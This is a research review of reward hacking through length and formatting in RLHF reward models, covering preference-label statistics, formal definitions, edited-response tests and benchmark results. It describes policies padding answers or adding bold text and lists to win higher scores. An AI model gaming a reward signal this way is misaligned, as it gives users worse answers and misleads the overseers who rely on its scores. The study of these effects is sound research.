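# Reward hacking through response length and formatting in reward models

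## Reward models, preference data and what makes a feature spurious

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to measure how good the response is. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person, or sometimes another AI system, picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. They then adjust a language model so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is one of the standard ways to turn a raw language model into a usable assistant.

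A reward model's score is only a stand-in for quality. Good answers are often longer and more neatly laid out than bad ones, so a reward model can end up giving credit for length or layout in themselves. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found this for length. A language model optimised against such a reward model may then write longer or more heavily formatted answers whether or not they are better.

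### From comparisons to a score

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual sequence, which starts with a language model already trained on example answers. The model produces two responses to a prompt, and a labeller marks one as preferred. Thousands of these preference pairs make up the training data. The reward model normally begins as a copy of the language model, with an added final layer that outputs one number.

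The labels can come from sources other than paid raters. Singhal and colleagues used three datasets. One had human annotations, another took its labels from upvotes on Stack Exchange answers, and the third was synthetic. In the synthetic dataset, the worse response came from a prompt with an added instruction, such as a request for unhelpful output.

Suppose a prompt asks whether water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain than at sea level. One response reads, "Yes. Air pressure is lower up there, so water boils at a lower temperature." The other has a heading, three bullet points and several phrases in bold, but incorrectly says that cold mountain air raises the boiling point. A labeller who knows some physics picks the short, correct response.

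To learn from that choice, the reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring response A to response B depend on the gap between their scores r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice:

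loss = −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If the short answer scores 2 and the formatted wrong one scores 1, the margin is 1 and the predicted probability that the labeller prefers the short answer is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller picked the short answer and 1.31 if the labeller picked the wrong one, which had a predicted probability of 0.27. The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin has a magnitude of one minus the probability of the labelled choice, so it is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. The reward model therefore learns mostly from pairs that it ranks differently from the labeller or scores almost equally.

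This formula has no term for correctness or length, so a reward model can lower its loss by using any property of the text that helps predict the labels.

Only differences in score between responses to the same prompt matter. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability and the same loss as 2 and 1. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends on the prompt alone, and show that equivalent functions imply the same preferences and the same optimal language model. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, use causal inference to reach the same conclusion that, under suitable assumptions, the data identify differences in reward but not its absolute level. So if a long answer to one prompt scores 4 and a short answer to another prompt scores 2, we can't conclude anything about length, because the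 gap may be due entirely to the prompts.

### Optimising the score

The simplest way to use a finished reward model is best-of-n, which draws n responses from the language model and keeps the one with the highest score. This shifts the distribution of answers users receive without changing the language model. Researchers measure the shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n. The divergence is about 1.8 for sixteen draws and about 5.9 for a thousand, so the method searches close to the starting model even when n is large.

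Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights. In this setting the language model is called the policy, and the usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes high-scoring responses more probable in small steps. Left alone, this process can drift into text that no labeller ever compared, so developers subtract a KL penalty. The quantity to maximise becomes

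expected score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

with β setting how much movement costs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) states the same idea as a budget: get the highest score available while the divergence stays below a limit K. The penalty restrains the policy without correcting the reward model. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues it worked much like stopping the training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

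Rafailov and colleagues give an exact solution to the penalised objective. The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the starting model by e^(score/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. A third answer to the mountain question might give the same correct explanation as the short one, but restate the question first and repeat its conclusion twice. If this padded answer scores 2.5 and the short one scores 2, then with β at 0.1 the exact solution multiplies the odds of the padded answer over the short one by e^5, or about 148. Real training runs stop short of the exact solution, but a half-point error in the score can still have a large effect on the output.

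Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same solution in reverse, deriving the scores from the best policy. Each score equals β × ln(policy probability / starting probability) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt, so developers can put the log-ratio straight into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the language model on the preference pairs, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The model still learns an implicit reward, which can pick up any feature that happens to predict the labels, because the loss and the pairs are the same as those used to train a reward model.

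### Reward hacking, and the error that makes it possible

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, which occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot cleaning a house with three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy gives a point only for the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores higher on it than one that cleans the bedroom and kitchen, though the owner would prefer the latter. No such reversal exists if the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom.

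Nearly all pairs of reward functions are hackable. Across all stochastic policies, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. No realistic reward model meets either condition. But Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward does not guarantee that hacking will happen.

A reward model can therefore learn a wrong dependence, such as a bonus for padding, without a policy exploiting it. Writers often use the same name for the dependence and its exploitation. For example, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) applies "reward hacking" to a reward model that assigns high scores for superficial attributes, before any policy is involved.

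Longer answers after training do not by themselves prove that the reward model is at fault, because it may correctly give higher scores to complete explanations, which take more words. Conversely, a reward model can overrate padding without making answers longer if all the candidates in a best-of-n draw are about equally long, or if a heavy KL penalty keeps the policy close to the original model.

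Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, find the earlier definition too strict to be useful and propose another. They require a proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true reward than that base policy. This definition excludes silly cases, such as optimising the exact opposite of what one wants, and sets a threshold for hacking. That threshold is hard to meet for length and formatting. A policy that pads every answer but still achieves a somewhat higher true reward than its starting model does not count as hacking, even if a better reward model would have produced the same improvement in half the words.

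*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed reward signals from loosely constrained environments, where the scoring rule may be reasonable but the system finds a bug or a loophole around the task. Reward hacking through length and formatting exploits flawed signals. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, class it as "feature-level" exploitation, which they describe as the most common form.

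### What "spurious" means

Machine-learning researchers informally use "spurious correlation" to mean a model's dependence on something that an analyst thinks should not matter. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this idea. Let Z be the suspect property, such as length, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z were z and all else were unchanged. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same condition to reward models.

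A spurious feature is a property that predicts the preference label in the training data but should not by itself change the score. We can check whether a feature predicts the label by counting. Whether it should change the score depends on what the reward model is for, and Veitch and colleagues say each analyst has to decide that for their own use. A spurious feature can lower the score as well as raise it. For example, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports standard reward models that give longer mathematics answers lower scores.

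This is awkward to apply to length, because nobody can change the length of a text and nothing else. Wang and colleagues note that it is hard to write a 50-word counterpart of a 100-word response, since cutting half the words usually cuts content too. Any measurement of length bias therefore depends on someone's judgment of which words were unnecessary.

The word also covers three situations that call for different responses, and the three answers about boiling water help to tell them apart.

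*The feature merely accompanies quality.* Complete answers usually need some elaboration, so answers that are both complete and succinct are rare, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out. Raters who don't care about length may therefore still prefer the longer response most of the time. Srivastava and colleagues base their formal definition on this case, in which length and formatting carry no further information about an answer's true reward once the prompt and the answer's causal attributes (such as factuality and relevance) are known.

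Raters of this kind would rate the short correct answer and the padded one equally, and would prefer both to the formatted wrong one. A reward model that had learned to treat length as a sign of completeness would score the padded answer highest. A model that gave enough credit for formatting would score the wrong answer highest. In both cases its ranking would differ from that of the raters whose choices it is trained to predict, and more comparisons of this sort from the same raters would show the mistake.

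*Raters reward the feature, but the designer does not want it rewarded.* Wang and colleagues draw this as an arrow directly from length to the human label. Raters pick a padded answer over a short one, and a hurried rater may also pick a formatted but wrong one. A reward model that reproduces these choices has made no statistical error. More labels from the same raters would only reinforce its ranking, so the designer has to change the instructions, the raters or the target.

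There is evidence that people behave like this, but it is hard to interpret. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 responses that 1,396 people had rated on a scale of 1 to 100. Among answers to the same prompt, a one standard deviation increase in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, and the same increase in lists and headings with a rating 1.93 points higher. Neither feature was included in an earlier survey that asked participants what they valued in AI responses. The estimates control for which model wrote the answer and for ten other measured features, but they are still associations. The median response was 57 words long, so many of the longer ones may have been more useful. However, people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, which suggests that at least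 some of the effect is a response to length itself.

In the legal tasks of *JudgmentBench* (2026), the better outputs were also longer, so the researchers regenerated the worse output in 300 comparisons to reverse which one was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the original above-chance preference for the better output is associated with length. They decline to call this a bias because good legal work often depends on edge cases and careful qualification, which take space. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that annotators preferred longer responses only up to the point where repetition became a problem.

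*The feature is valuable for some prompts and not for others.* Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness: a summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing. Under the annotation guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), two responses of the same length can count as verbose or succinct depending on the prompt. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges, when discussing the limits of its correction, that some users explicitly ask for long responses. In the ratings Chen and colleagues studied, length counted for more when the prompt was longer and when the conversation was about a controversial topic.

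For the boiling-water question as asked, the short correct answer is best and the padded one is slightly worse. If the user had wanted an explanation for a class of twelve-year-olds, a longer answer would deserve the higher score, but only if the extra words explained something, which the padding doesn't. Bullet points might suit that request too, but the formatted answer would still be wrong. A reward model therefore makes errors if it applies the same length bonus to every prompt or ignores length altogether.

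## Length and formatting in preference data

A reward model can learn a length bias from its labels if the preferred response is usually longer. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted words and formatting in four public collections of preference pairs. The preferred responses were longer on average in all four.

| Preference data | Judge | Pairs | Preferred (mean words) | Rejected (mean words) |
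|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Arena | People | 49,865 | 192 | 160 |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 169,927 | 325 | 239 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 61,135 | 198 | 175 |
| RLHFlow | Mixed | 700,000 | 167 | 140 |

LMSYS-Arena contains votes from a public website where users compare two chatbots. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's response with a reference response, also from GPT-4. UltraFeedback contains GPT-4's ratings of responses from several models, and RLHFlow merges older datasets.

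Preferred responses were 20% longer than rejected ones in the human votes and 36% longer in AlpacaEval. Bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone were also more common in the responses that people and GPT-4 preferred, and GPT-4's preference was usually stronger. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, but people did not. Both are rare, however. In AlpacaEval, emojis appeared in 2.0% of preferred responses and 1.4% of rejected ones, and links appeared in 1.6% and 1.3%.

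These numbers describe the models and judges of 2024 and earlier. They allow only a rough comparison between people and GPT-4 as judges, because the prompts and responses also differ. Every AlpacaEval pair includes the GPT-4 reference response, which averages 363 words according to *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024). Weak models that write short answers and lose on merit would widen the length gap between winning and losing responses even if the judge ignored length.

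*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds a consistent but modest tendency for preferred responses to be longer than rejected ones in HH-RLHF, an older preference dataset from Anthropic. The two groups overlap so heavily in length that length alone cannot separate them.

### Newer measurements

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users compare two anonymous chatbots. They predicted each vote using the identities of the two models and the differences in formatting, length and language between their answers.

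An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 27% higher odds of winning when bold was the only formatting feature in the analysis. The figure fell to 19% when the analysis also included headers, lists, emojis and code blocks, and to 11% when length and several measures of vocabulary and readability were added. Between otherwise evenly matched answers, 11% higher odds means winning about 52.6% of the time. The estimate for lists shrank even more, from 17% to less than 2%.

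Long answers tend to have more bold text and more lists, so the effects of these features can't be cleanly separated using these votes. The full analysis estimates 8% higher odds for length itself, but this doesn't cleanly isolate length either, because one of the vocabulary measures falls automatically as a text gets longer and so absorbs part of length's effect.

The association with formatting also depends on the type of request. Responses with more bold text won more often for explanations, summaries, advice and code, but not for translations. Responses with code blocks won more often for coding requests and less often for writing tasks, which may be why code blocks made almost no difference overall. Zilinskas and colleagues treat these breakdowns as exploratory because they sorted the prompts with keyword rules that nobody has validated on this data.

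Datasets also differ in how much a reward model could learn from them about formatting. If both responses in a pair have similar formatting, the label carries almost no information about which formatting is preferred. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) estimates that one response has more structured formatting than the other in 71% of pairs in general arena data, 47% in MultiPref, and 20% in PRISM, the source of the ratings Chen and colleagues studied.

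All of these studies began with a list of features to measure. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search for features. A language model read examples without their labels and proposed surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. They kept the patterns that predicted the label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. They ran this search separately on each of the six subsets of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for testing reward models. The table gives some of the results, with an odds ratio of 1 meaning no association.

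| Subset | Feature of the response | Associated with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.1 |
| Factuality | Section headers | Chosen | 2.8 |
| Safety | Apologetic language | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Safety | Eight or more line breaks | Rejected | 2.0 |
| Math | The phrase "step by step" | Chosen | 3.8 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.0 |
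| Precise_IF | None of 95 candidates | – | – |

In the Focus subset, 82% of responses with more than 300 words were rejected ones, compared with about 42% of shorter responses, a figure implied by the odds ratio. Ravuru and Srivastava say that this recovers the format bias that Zhang and colleagues reported, but the direction is the opposite, because long, heavily formatted responses in Focus tend to be the rejected ones. A reward model that favors length would score lower on Focus than it would if it judged content alone, and one that penalizes length would score higher. Ravuru and Srivastava did not run any reward model on the benchmark, so their results describe only its labels.

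### Where the correlation comes from

People prefer longer answers partly because they often contain more. In Chen and colleagues' data, people perceived longer responses as more factual, more informative and covering more viewpoints. They also perceived responses with lists and headings as more helpful. The study did not check whether the longer responses were more factual, so people may have judged this correctly, or the length may have created that impression.

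Part of the link between length and winning also comes from which models wrote the answers. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) compared the length of models' answers with reference answers that were meant to be just long enough. Models from the GPT-3 family mostly wrote one to three times as much as the reference. GPT-4, Llama 2 and Gemma 2 mostly wrote three to ten times as much, and Llama 3.1 and Phi-3 often wrote more than ten times as much. Later models have tended to be both wordier and better, though this order is not a ranking by ability. A dataset that pairs old models with new ones can therefore link length to winning even if its raters are indifferent to length.

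In the French votes, models that used more bold text, lists and headers also had higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. When Zilinskas and colleagues analyzed all the features together, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 29% higher odds of winning. This fell to 11% when they controlled for which model wrote each answer.

Differences between models can't fully explain the link between length and ratings, however. In later turns of the PRISM conversations, people rated two responses that the same model had written to the same message. A one-standard-deviation increase in length was still associated with a rating 1.84 points higher on the 100-point scale.

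Raters may also judge by length because they have little time. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare two pieces of legal work, which is enough to read about 460 words at an ordinary speed of roughly 240 words a minute. Yet in half of the comparisons, the two outputs differed in length by about 600 words or more. Each lawyer compared three outputs in all possible pairs, so they had often seen some of the text before, but many of them probably still skimmed. The researchers suggest that the speed of these comparisons may partly reflect shortcuts such as favouring the longer output.

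Their lawyers were no more likely to pick the longer output when the difference in length was very large. That would make sense if raters notice which output is longer but pay little attention to how much longer it is.

Votes on Compar:IA offer weaker evidence about attention. In an analysis of formatting alone, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning after a single exchange, but only 7% higher odds in longer conversations. People who have worked with an answer for several turns may care less about how it looks. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so those who do may differ in other ways.

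When the judge is an AI model, its preferences affect the labels. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studied AI judges of medical answers, comparing answers to the same question under the same judge and adjusting for which model wrote them. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better on one set of questions and 3.00 places better on simulated six-turn conversations. These results alone don't show that the judges overvalued length, because doctors might also have ranked the longer answers higher.

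In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), which tests answers to questions about software code, the gap between AI and human scores rose slightly with answer length. The correlation was 0.18, so length accounted for about 3% of the variation in the gap. The AI judges gave lower scores than people did to short, medium and long answers. Zhang and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 favors longer answers more than people do may therefore not hold to the same degree for every judge and task.

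Labelling instructions matter too. UltraFeedback had the smallest relative difference in length in Zhang and colleagues' table, although GPT-4 judged both it and AlpacaEval. Its instructions asked GPT-4 to score instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately, and the average of the four scores decided the preference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this drew attention away from format. This is plausible, but the two datasets also have different prompts and responses.

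In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers from the same pool judged the same tasks in two ways. The researchers generated outputs at three intended levels of quality, and in 99.3% of direct comparisons the output meant to be better was also longer. Lawyers who compared outputs directly preferred the one meant to be better 67% of the time. When lawyers scored outputs one at a time against a detailed list of criteria, the output meant to be better scored higher only 54% of the time, counting ties as half.

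The detailed criteria nearly removed the advantage of both the longer output and the better output. They may have stopped lawyers from rewarding length, or they may have missed real differences in quality. A developer who sees the length gap shrink after rewriting the instructions likewise can't tell from that alone which of the two happened.

### The case for length as a sign of quality

If longer answers are more complete on average, a rater who can't check every claim in two answers has a reason to lean towards the longer one. The correlation between length and preference in the labels is then information about quality, and correcting for length would discard some of it. Zilinskas and colleagues make this point about their own analysis.

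Their data offer some support. Among shorter answers, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had 45% higher odds of winning. Among answers of above-average length, the increase was 6%. We would expect this if raters valued completeness, since short answers are more likely to leave out something important. The site also publishes a ranking that adjusts for style, but adjusting for formatting did not bring the researchers' own ranking closer to any of the seven independent capability benchmarks they checked.

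Chen and colleagues searched participants' written feedback and found that 24% had asked for a longer or more detailed response at least once, while 7% had asked for a shorter one. The search missed many indirect requests. More importantly, the responses in that dataset were mostly short, whereas the median answer on Compar:IA was 691 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so these requests are weak evidence of what Compar:IA users wanted.

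Hu and colleagues turn the defence of length into a theory. They assume that the quality a judge sees in a response z to an instruction x has two parts:

quality(z | x) ∝ desirability(z | x) + information mass(z | x)

Desirability covers things like correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, measured by conditional entropy. Entropy rose with word count in GPT-4's responses. On this account, judges prefer longer responses mainly because those contain more information.

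To test this, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write answers under different instructions and then judge them against its ordinary answers. Repeating an ordinary answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and the repeated version won less than half of the time. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost heavily, although their entropy was close to that of the ordinary answers. When Hu and colleagues asked for more or less detail, without asking for worse content, detailed answers beat ordinary ones and ordinary ones beat concise ones, and entropy followed the same order.

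Human judges gave similar results. They preferred the concise answers to the ordinary ones 10.8% of the time and the detailed answers 61.6% of the time. Hu and colleagues then compared each answer with a GPT-4 answer in the same 200-word length range. The concise answers won 29.6% of the time and the detailed ones 56.0%, so much of the original difference depended on the length of the competing answer.

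These experiments are good evidence that GPT-4 was not judging answers by length alone. In the boiling-water example from earlier, the padded answer repeats its conclusion twice, and a judge like this might well give it a lower score. But the tests used very obvious padding, so they don't show how GPT-4 would judge an answer padded with a polite introduction, a few unnecessary caveats and a summary.

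The theory is also hard to prove wrong. Hu and colleagues define desirability as the probability that the judge accepts the response. If two answers have the same entropy and one loses, they can always attribute the loss to lower desirability, as they do for the repeated answer. GPT-4 also wrote the answers, supplied the reference answers and acted as the main judge, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that its preferences may have affected the results.

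Even if the theory is right, it only partly rebuts the charge of bias. Entropy measures how much information a response contains, but a reader may not want all of it. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, which asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred an answer of several hundred words, while people preferred a much shorter one because the question was simple. A judge that rewards unwanted information is still biased, though the bias is better described as a preference for excess information than for long answers.

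Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, cite this theory when they note that spurious correlation alone does not explain length bias well. They still count it as a bias when a verbose style leads a reward model to prefer a wrong answer to a correct one. That standard seems right to me for factual questions, where extra information can't make up for a false answer, but it is harder to apply to advice or creative writing.

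### What the labels leave open

Statistics on preference labels cannot show whether length and formatting themselves influence raters. If bold text and good explanations tend to appear together, votes for good explanations will look like votes for bold text. Adjusting for more features helps only if those features capture what the raters cared about, and none of the Compar:IA analyses adjusted for whether an answer was correct. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that answering the question would require an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed.

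The length reversal in *JudgmentBench*, described earlier, comes closer to such an experiment. Lawyers preferred the better output in 70.3% of comparisons without the reversal and 43.7% with it, so length, or something that came with it, clearly influenced them. But the model wrote new text to reach the target length, and some of that text may have been useful legal analysis.

The labels also can't show whether a model trained on them will use the feature. Ravuru and Srivastava trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the same data to classify whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. They then edited sentences to remove a surface pattern while keeping the correct answer the same. BERT's predictions depended on nine of the ten patterns tested, and RoBERTa's on six. The three patterns that affected only BERT had odds ratios between 3.4 and 8.1 in the data. In a similar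 test on film reviews, none of 13 word patterns had a detectable effect on BERT's predictions, although the patterns were strongly associated with the labels.

Reward models vary in the same way. Fein and colleagues found that an older model favoured verbose correct answers, while several newer ones penalised them, after developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length.

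## Tests of finished reward models with edited responses

Anyone who can run a reward model can edit a response and see how its score changes, an experiment that preference labels alone don't allow. A researcher makes an edited pair, two versions of one response that differ as nearly as possible in a single feature, and scores both against the same prompt. In the boiling-water example, the pair could be the short correct answer and the same answer with "lower temperature" in bold. The words are identical, so any margin between the two scores comes from the markup.

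One pair reveals little, so researchers average over many. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define a reward model's bias strength for a feature as

average of [r(prompt, version with the feature) − r(prompt, version without it)]

Other studies report a win rate, the share of pairs in which the version with the feature scores higher. The win rate can be high even when the bias strength is low. A reward model that adds a hundredth of a point for bold text in every pair has a win rate of 100% and a bias strength of 0.01. A bonus that small would rarely change the ranking of two different answers.

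### Why a correlation is weaker evidence

An easier test is to score a large set of ordinary responses and correlate the scores with length. But, as with preference labels, a correlation may arise because longer responses are more complete. Scores for different prompts also aren't comparable.

Fein and colleagues had five reward models score 64 responses to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts. Across all responses, the absolute correlation between score and length averaged 0.32 for the five models, but among responses to the same prompt it averaged only 0.10. Much of the overall correlation therefore came from differences between prompts, which do not affect which response best-of-n selects.

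Comparing responses to the same prompt does not solve the first problem. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) imagine a dataset in which very negative texts also have more typos. A reward model that reacted only to typos would then seem to respond to sentiment.

### Rewriting twice

A short program can delete bold markers, but changing length or tone means rewriting the text. Researchers usually ask a language model to do this, and it may change more than they asked for. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, even when they told it to change only one property. Comparing an original with its rewrite then measures the combined effect of the requested change and the corrections.

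Their method, RATE, handles this by rewriting every response twice and leaving the original out of the comparison. For length, it works as follows.

1. Label each response in a dataset as long or short.
2. Ask a language model to rewrite each one to the opposite length and change nothing else.
3. Ask it to rewrite the result back to the original length.
4. Score the two rewrites and subtract the short version's score from the long version's.
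5. Average these differences over the dataset.

For a response y that was long to begin with, the difference is

r(lengthen(shorten(y))) − r(shorten(y))

and for one that was short it is

r(lengthen(y)) − r(shorten(lengthen(y)))

Both texts in each comparison have now passed through the language model. If it corrects typos every time, neither text has any, so the corrections don't affect the comparison.

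To test RATE, Reber and colleagues chose a feature that should not affect the score: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. The second rewrite started with a vowel again and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, but comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. Over the whole dataset, the estimates from simple averages and from single rewrites got worse as the researchers added more typos, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

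The proof that RATE works assumes that the side effects of rewriting do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the score independently of the feature under study. Reber and colleagues present these as sufficient conditions, which show that the method can work in at least some situations.

The first condition is doubtful for length. A language model may add a useful fact or a mistake when it lengthens an answer, and it has less opportunity to do either when it shortens one. Changes that happen in only one direction don't cancel, so RATE would count the added fact as part of the effect of length. Someone still has to read the rewrites and judge whether they are fair.

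Reber and colleagues applied RATE to several leading reward models of 2024 and estimated a much smaller effect of length than simple averages had suggested. They conclude that length bias may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. Their results are a good reason for caution about older evidence, but they do not fully support that conclusion. An average effect near zero can result from a bonus for longer responses on some prompts and a penalty on others, and even a small average effect can matter once a policy is optimised against the score.

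### Format in 2024 and after

To test formatting, Zhang and colleagues collected responses from seven language models to prompts from LMSYS-Arena. For each of six formatting patterns, they selected responses that contained the pattern and removed it, which gave 200 pairs of original and edited responses per pattern. GPT-4 Turbo and six open models that can act as judges or reward models then evaluated the pairs. The table gives the win rate of the original responses, with ties counted as half a win.

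| Model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (judge) | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 80.5% | 87.25% | 88.75% |
| Skywork-Critic (judge) | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 77.75% | 75% | 85% |
| Pairwise-model (compares two responses) | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.25% | 84.75% | 47.75% |
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 27% | 28.5% |
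| FsfairX (reward model) | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias (reward model) | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% | 30.5% |
| Zephyr (implicit reward from DPO) | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% | 72% | 58% | 21% |

With 200 pairs, an indifferent model's preference rate would usually be between about 43% and 57%. Most of the rates in the table are outside that range, some above and some below. Six of the seven models preferred bold text, five of them in almost 90% of cases or more. Results for emojis varied much more, with Skywork-Critic nearly always preferring them and FsfairX usually marking them down.

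ArmoRM scores several qualities of a response separately before combining them. It was close to neutral on lists and emojis but preferred bold text 98% of the time.

OffsetBias is FsfairX trained further on data meant to remove several known biases. Its preference for bold text is weaker than FsfairX's, but its preference for lists is stronger. Zhang and colleagues note that the extra data did not explicitly address formatting. Reber and colleagues compared the same two models and estimated that the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and that OffsetBias may have started to penalise complex answers.

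Zhang and colleagues treat a model as unbiased if it scores 50%. This makes sense for bold text, but I would be less strict about lists and links, because removing a link removes information and a recipe without numbered steps is harder to follow. The edits also only removed formatting. Removing a list from a response whose writer chose to use one may have a different effect from adding a list to plain prose, which is why RATE can report the two effects separately.

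Wang and colleagues repeated this kind of test on a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. Three language models from different companies made the edits and were told to preserve the facts, the length and all other formatting. Across 512 varied prompts, the reward model again favoured bold text, but none of the other six formatting features tested. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. This preference may well be correct for how-to guides, and an average over all prompts would have hidden it.

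We need to know what people think of the same pairs before we can call any of these preferences a mistake. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2026) compared models' choices with people's on pairs in which one response had a single feature exaggerated: length, structure, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Models preferred the exaggerated version in more than 60% of pairs, and their choices differed from people's in about 40%. On average, the five features had a correlation of −0.12 with human preference labels and +0.36 with the labels of a strong reward model.

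A preference for formatting does the most harm when it outweighs correctness. Liu and colleagues built the RM-Bench benchmark (2025) to test for this. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, each written in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings, lists and bold text. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons. The styles match in three, the correct response has the more elaborate style in three, and the incorrect response does in the other three.

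The last three make up the hard subset, where a reward model that gives higher scores for detail and formatting will tend to choose the wrong answer. A leading reward model of 2024 got 46.6% of these comparisons right, worse than guessing. That figure predates reward models trained on data curated to remove a preference for length, so it may not describe current ones.

### When longer answers lose

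Fein and colleagues found the opposite mistake, a penalty for verbose answers, when they tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics, where a solution can grow longer without becoming more or less correct. The oldest model, released by the OpenAssistant project in 2023, uses a small language model called DeBERTa. Three come from Skywork's second series, including the one that Wang and colleagues studied, and the fifth comes from the Allen Institute for AI.

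The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B attempt each problem 100 times and picked one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184, so length gave neither much of an advantage. The same model then rewrote the correct solutions at two to three times the length, averaging 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

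| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones of similar length. Its 83.7% accuracy on verbose solutions reflects a bias towards longer responses, which in this case were the correct ones. The other four models usually scored the correct solution higher, but did so less often when it was verbose. The Allen Institute model scored the wrong solution above the concise correct one 19% of the time, and above the verbose correct one 44% of the time.

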